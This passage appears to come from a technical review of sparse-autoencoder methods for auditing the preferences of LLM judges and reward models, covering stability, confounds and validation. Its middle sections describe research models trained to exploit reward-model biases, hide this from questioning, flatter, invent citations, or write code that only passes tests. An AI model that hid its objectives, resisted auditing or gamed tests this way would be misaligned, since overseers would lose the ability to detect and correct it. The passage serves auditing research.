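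Some direct evidence suggests that SAEs are good at discovery. Movva and colleagues compared their SAE method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles. On each of five datasets, they took the top ten features or principles from each method and tested which ones predicted human choices after adjusting for length. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both methods in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The principles also missed Chatbot Arena users' preference for unsafe answers. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since a language model had to annotate each pair for the principles. Nobody has published the same comparison for judges.

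### Rival explanations for an axis

Wedgwood and colleagues report an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 for their SAE features but don't report one for word count alone. If a judge picked the longer answer 61% of the time, a predictor based only on which answer was longer would also have an AUC of about 0.61. The reported figures therefore don't show that the features predict anything beyond length. Delta win-rate adjusts for length, but only for one axis at a time. To test the whole set, researchers could compare a regression on length alone with one on length and all 32 features.

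Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the most convincing test of this kind, though they tested a probe rather than a set of axes. Their probe still agreed with people far more often than the judges' verdicts did on pairs where length favoured neither answer.

One axis can also be a proxy for another. The three axes related to refusals in the judge study may all reflect a single preference. A regression on all 18 named axes at once would help tell them apart, although it can't separate axes that nearly always occur together.

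An axis found in embeddings has no counterpart inside the judge that a researcher could steer. The natural way to test whether the axis causes verdicts is to turn its name into an instruction for rewriting answers, then compare the effect on verdicts with that of an unrelated edit of the same length.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the true features of the data, those trained with different seeds should learn mostly the same features.

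Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing up the features of two SAEs trained with different seeds so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Unshared features could still have descriptions that scored well. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description that scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner was 0.10.

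Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the feature descriptions could still score highly. Checking stability can therefore reveal a failure that scoring the descriptions would miss.

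The unstable features rarely matched individually from one run to the next, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The SAEs seemed to divide up this region differently each time.

The same thing could happen with preference axes. Suppose a judge rewards warmth and ignores informality, and one SAE finds an axis for each, with weights of 1 and 0. Another SAE might divide the same differences into a "warm and casual" axis, $(\text{warmth}+\text{informality})/\sqrt2$, and a "warm but formal" axis, $(\text{warmth}-\text{informality})/\sqrt2$, with weights of about 0.71 each. Both sets of axes predict the same verdicts, but the first suggests that informality has no effect, and the second that the judge rewards both casual and formal warmth.

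It's unclear how serious this problem is for SAEs with only 32 features. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more between seeds. But they also found that agreement rises with training, and the judge study had only 27,734 pairs to train on. An SAE this small takes little compute to train, so researchers could repeat the analysis with ten seeds and report only the axes that recur.

Movva and colleagues compared two seeds on HH-RLHF, one of their seven datasets. They matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run and found that the matches were generally close. They print five examples but give no overall rate of agreement. The method is also lenient because every feature has a nearest match. Many features in HH-RLHF concern refusals or evasions, so their descriptions would resemble one another anyway.

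### Axes that belong to the embedding model

The SAE in a preference study is trained on embeddings, with no input from the judge. Its axes show how the embedding model represents differences between answers, which may not be how the judge compares them. This is why the three judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' study have the same 18 axes and differ only in their deltas.

Changing the embedding model is one way to check how much the axes depend on it. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with an open embedding model and describe the matched features as very similar. Most of the five printed pairs support this, but one doesn't. In that pair, the original feature is about not giving instructions for a harmful or rude act, while its match is about responding briefly without specific information. If a judge preferred answers along this axis, a reader would infer caution about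 harm from the first name and a preference for short, vague answers from the second.

Wedgwood and colleagues don't report checking the axes with other seeds or another embedding model. Even if two embedding models produced the same axes, that wouldn't show that the judge uses those axes, since the embedding models may have learned similar things from similar text.

### Preferences that change with the data

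A stable axis can have different effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues annotated the same 12 concepts in five datasets and found that many preferences change size or even direction between them. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, whereas in PRISM a dislike of informality was the largest effect of all.

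Judges may be more consistent across datasets than the human choices, which different people made in each dataset. But triple spaces raised the scores of a single reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, on some topics and lowered them on others. Wedgwood and colleagues report one delta per axis for Community Alignment, PRISM and Chatbot Arena combined. If a judge had a delta of +10 points on half of the pairs and −10 on the other half, the combined delta would be about zero. Separate deltas for each dataset would show whether this happens, and could be calculated from the existing verdicts.

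### An auditing game

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural biases to check an audit against. Researchers can instead train a model to behave in a particular way and then ask auditors to find out what it learned.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model that exploited biases in reward models. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. Further training taught it to write answers that exploited these biases and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

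The study's interpretability audit used an SAE that had been exposed to the synthetic documents, but other methods also worked. When the model continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. The teams' success therefore doesn't show how much the SAE contributed.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built and released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B. It exploited even the five biases they had left out of the second stage of training. At first, two black-box methods, which use only the model's text, could reveal its objective. One was the continuation method, and the other had the model write the user's next message. After the team trained the model to resist questioning, both methods failed, and automated questioning produced almost no confessions.

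The researchers next used a public SAE that had been trained on the original Llama, not on their model or its documents. They looked at the 20 features with the highest total activation at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them was active on exactly the words where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding needless decimals or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents about reward model biases.

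The result is striking, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical content, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who saw it in a list of 20, described as "technical and scientific content", might well have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

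The audited model was also not an evaluator, since it wrote answers designed to please a reward model. Finding its objective meant finding what it had learned about evaluators, which is a different task from finding what an evaluator prefers. A closer test would use a reward model with a planted preference, such as the ones Zhang and colleagues trained to favour lists and bold text. Neither concept extraction study tested its method on such a model.

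### Later benchmarks with planted behaviours

Testing a method on a single model with a planted behaviour can make the method look better or worse than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

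The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. Three other tools did better than the SAE on this model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

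In another case, the SAE found relevant features, but the agent couldn't use them because it didn't work out which behaviour they pointed to. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

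Success depended heavily on the training recipe, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest recipe and 22.2% for the hardest. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence with other interpretability tools, such as steering. Large differences remained even after they accounted for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. The behaviour was often harder to find when they mixed it into a broader training process, which is more realistic, than when they added it at the end.

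So methods will probably do worse on natural behaviours than on planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also tests interpretability tools on planted behaviours, and says it is unclear whether gains there carry over. Failure on a planted behaviour is more informative than success. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow simple decision trees, so that researchers know the exact rule behind every decision, and argues that a method which struggles in such an easy setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. Researchers could do the same with judges, for example by training one to prefer answers with lists unless the answer exceeds 300 words, then checking whether a method finds both the preference and the exception.

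Researchers can also test an SAE directly by planting features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Both preference studies used an SAE that combines these two designs. Their SAEs have 32 features instead of thousands, so the percentages don't apply to them. But they probably also tend to learn frequent features over rare ones, because frequent features reduce the reconstruction error the most. If a judge always rejected answers containing a certain phrase, but the phrase appeared in only 0.5% of pairs, the SAE would probably have no feature for it.

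### How the main studies compare

In this table, "partly" covers weaker tests and mixed results. A dash means the criterion doesn't apply or no result discussed so far addresses it.

| Study | Label | Beyond length | Known bias | Planted bias | Causal effect | Stability | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Movva and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
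| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Xu and colleagues | – | – | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fein and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Movva and colleagues get "partly" for causal effect because they changed what a reward model learned by reversing votes on refusals, but they don't report the effect of reversing the same number of random votes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy get "partly" for planted biases because their test covered only the first round of proposals and three well-known attributes. Mukherjee and Sitaram's attention heads transferred to new benchmarks, but their probes mostly didn't.

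Mukherjee and Sitaram, and Xu and colleagues, have the best causal evidence, but both teams chose in advance which biases to study. The three studies that search for unknown preferences have weaker causal evidence or none. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy come closest to both finding unknown preferences and showing their causal effect, because their method tests each suggested preference by editing answers.

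### What a recovered bias proves

Wedgwood and colleagues present the judges' preference for refusals as validation of earlier findings, and they report preferences for concreteness and empathy as new. The method got the old finding right, but this is only weak evidence for the new ones.

If a method reports real drivers with probability $s$ and false ones with probability $f$, as before, each report multiplies the odds that the driver is real by $s/f$. With $s=0.9$, this factor is 9 if $f=0.1$ but only 2 if $f=0.45$. Trust in a new finding therefore depends on both $s$ and $f$, but recovering a known bias provides almost no evidence about $f$. A single recovery is weak evidence even about $s$, because one success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%.

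To estimate $f$, researchers need data that contain no effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses such data to test methods for auditing how combinations of personal attributes affect language models' answers. Its benchmark starts from real answers and plants effects in some datasets but not in others. Anything a method flags in a dataset without planted effects is a false positive.

A similar test for judges would take almost no effort: a researcher could shuffle a judge's verdicts among the answer pairs and compute the deltas again. With 18 axes and 90% confidence intervals, about two axes should appear to have an effect by chance.

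To test whether a gap between judges and people is due to chance, a researcher could swap the judge's verdict with the human choice in a random half of the pairs, record the largest gap on any axis, and repeat this many times. If gaps as large as seven points almost never appeared in the swapped data, chance would be unlikely to explain the judges' preference for empathy. The test would not show whether "empathy" is the right name for what they prefer.
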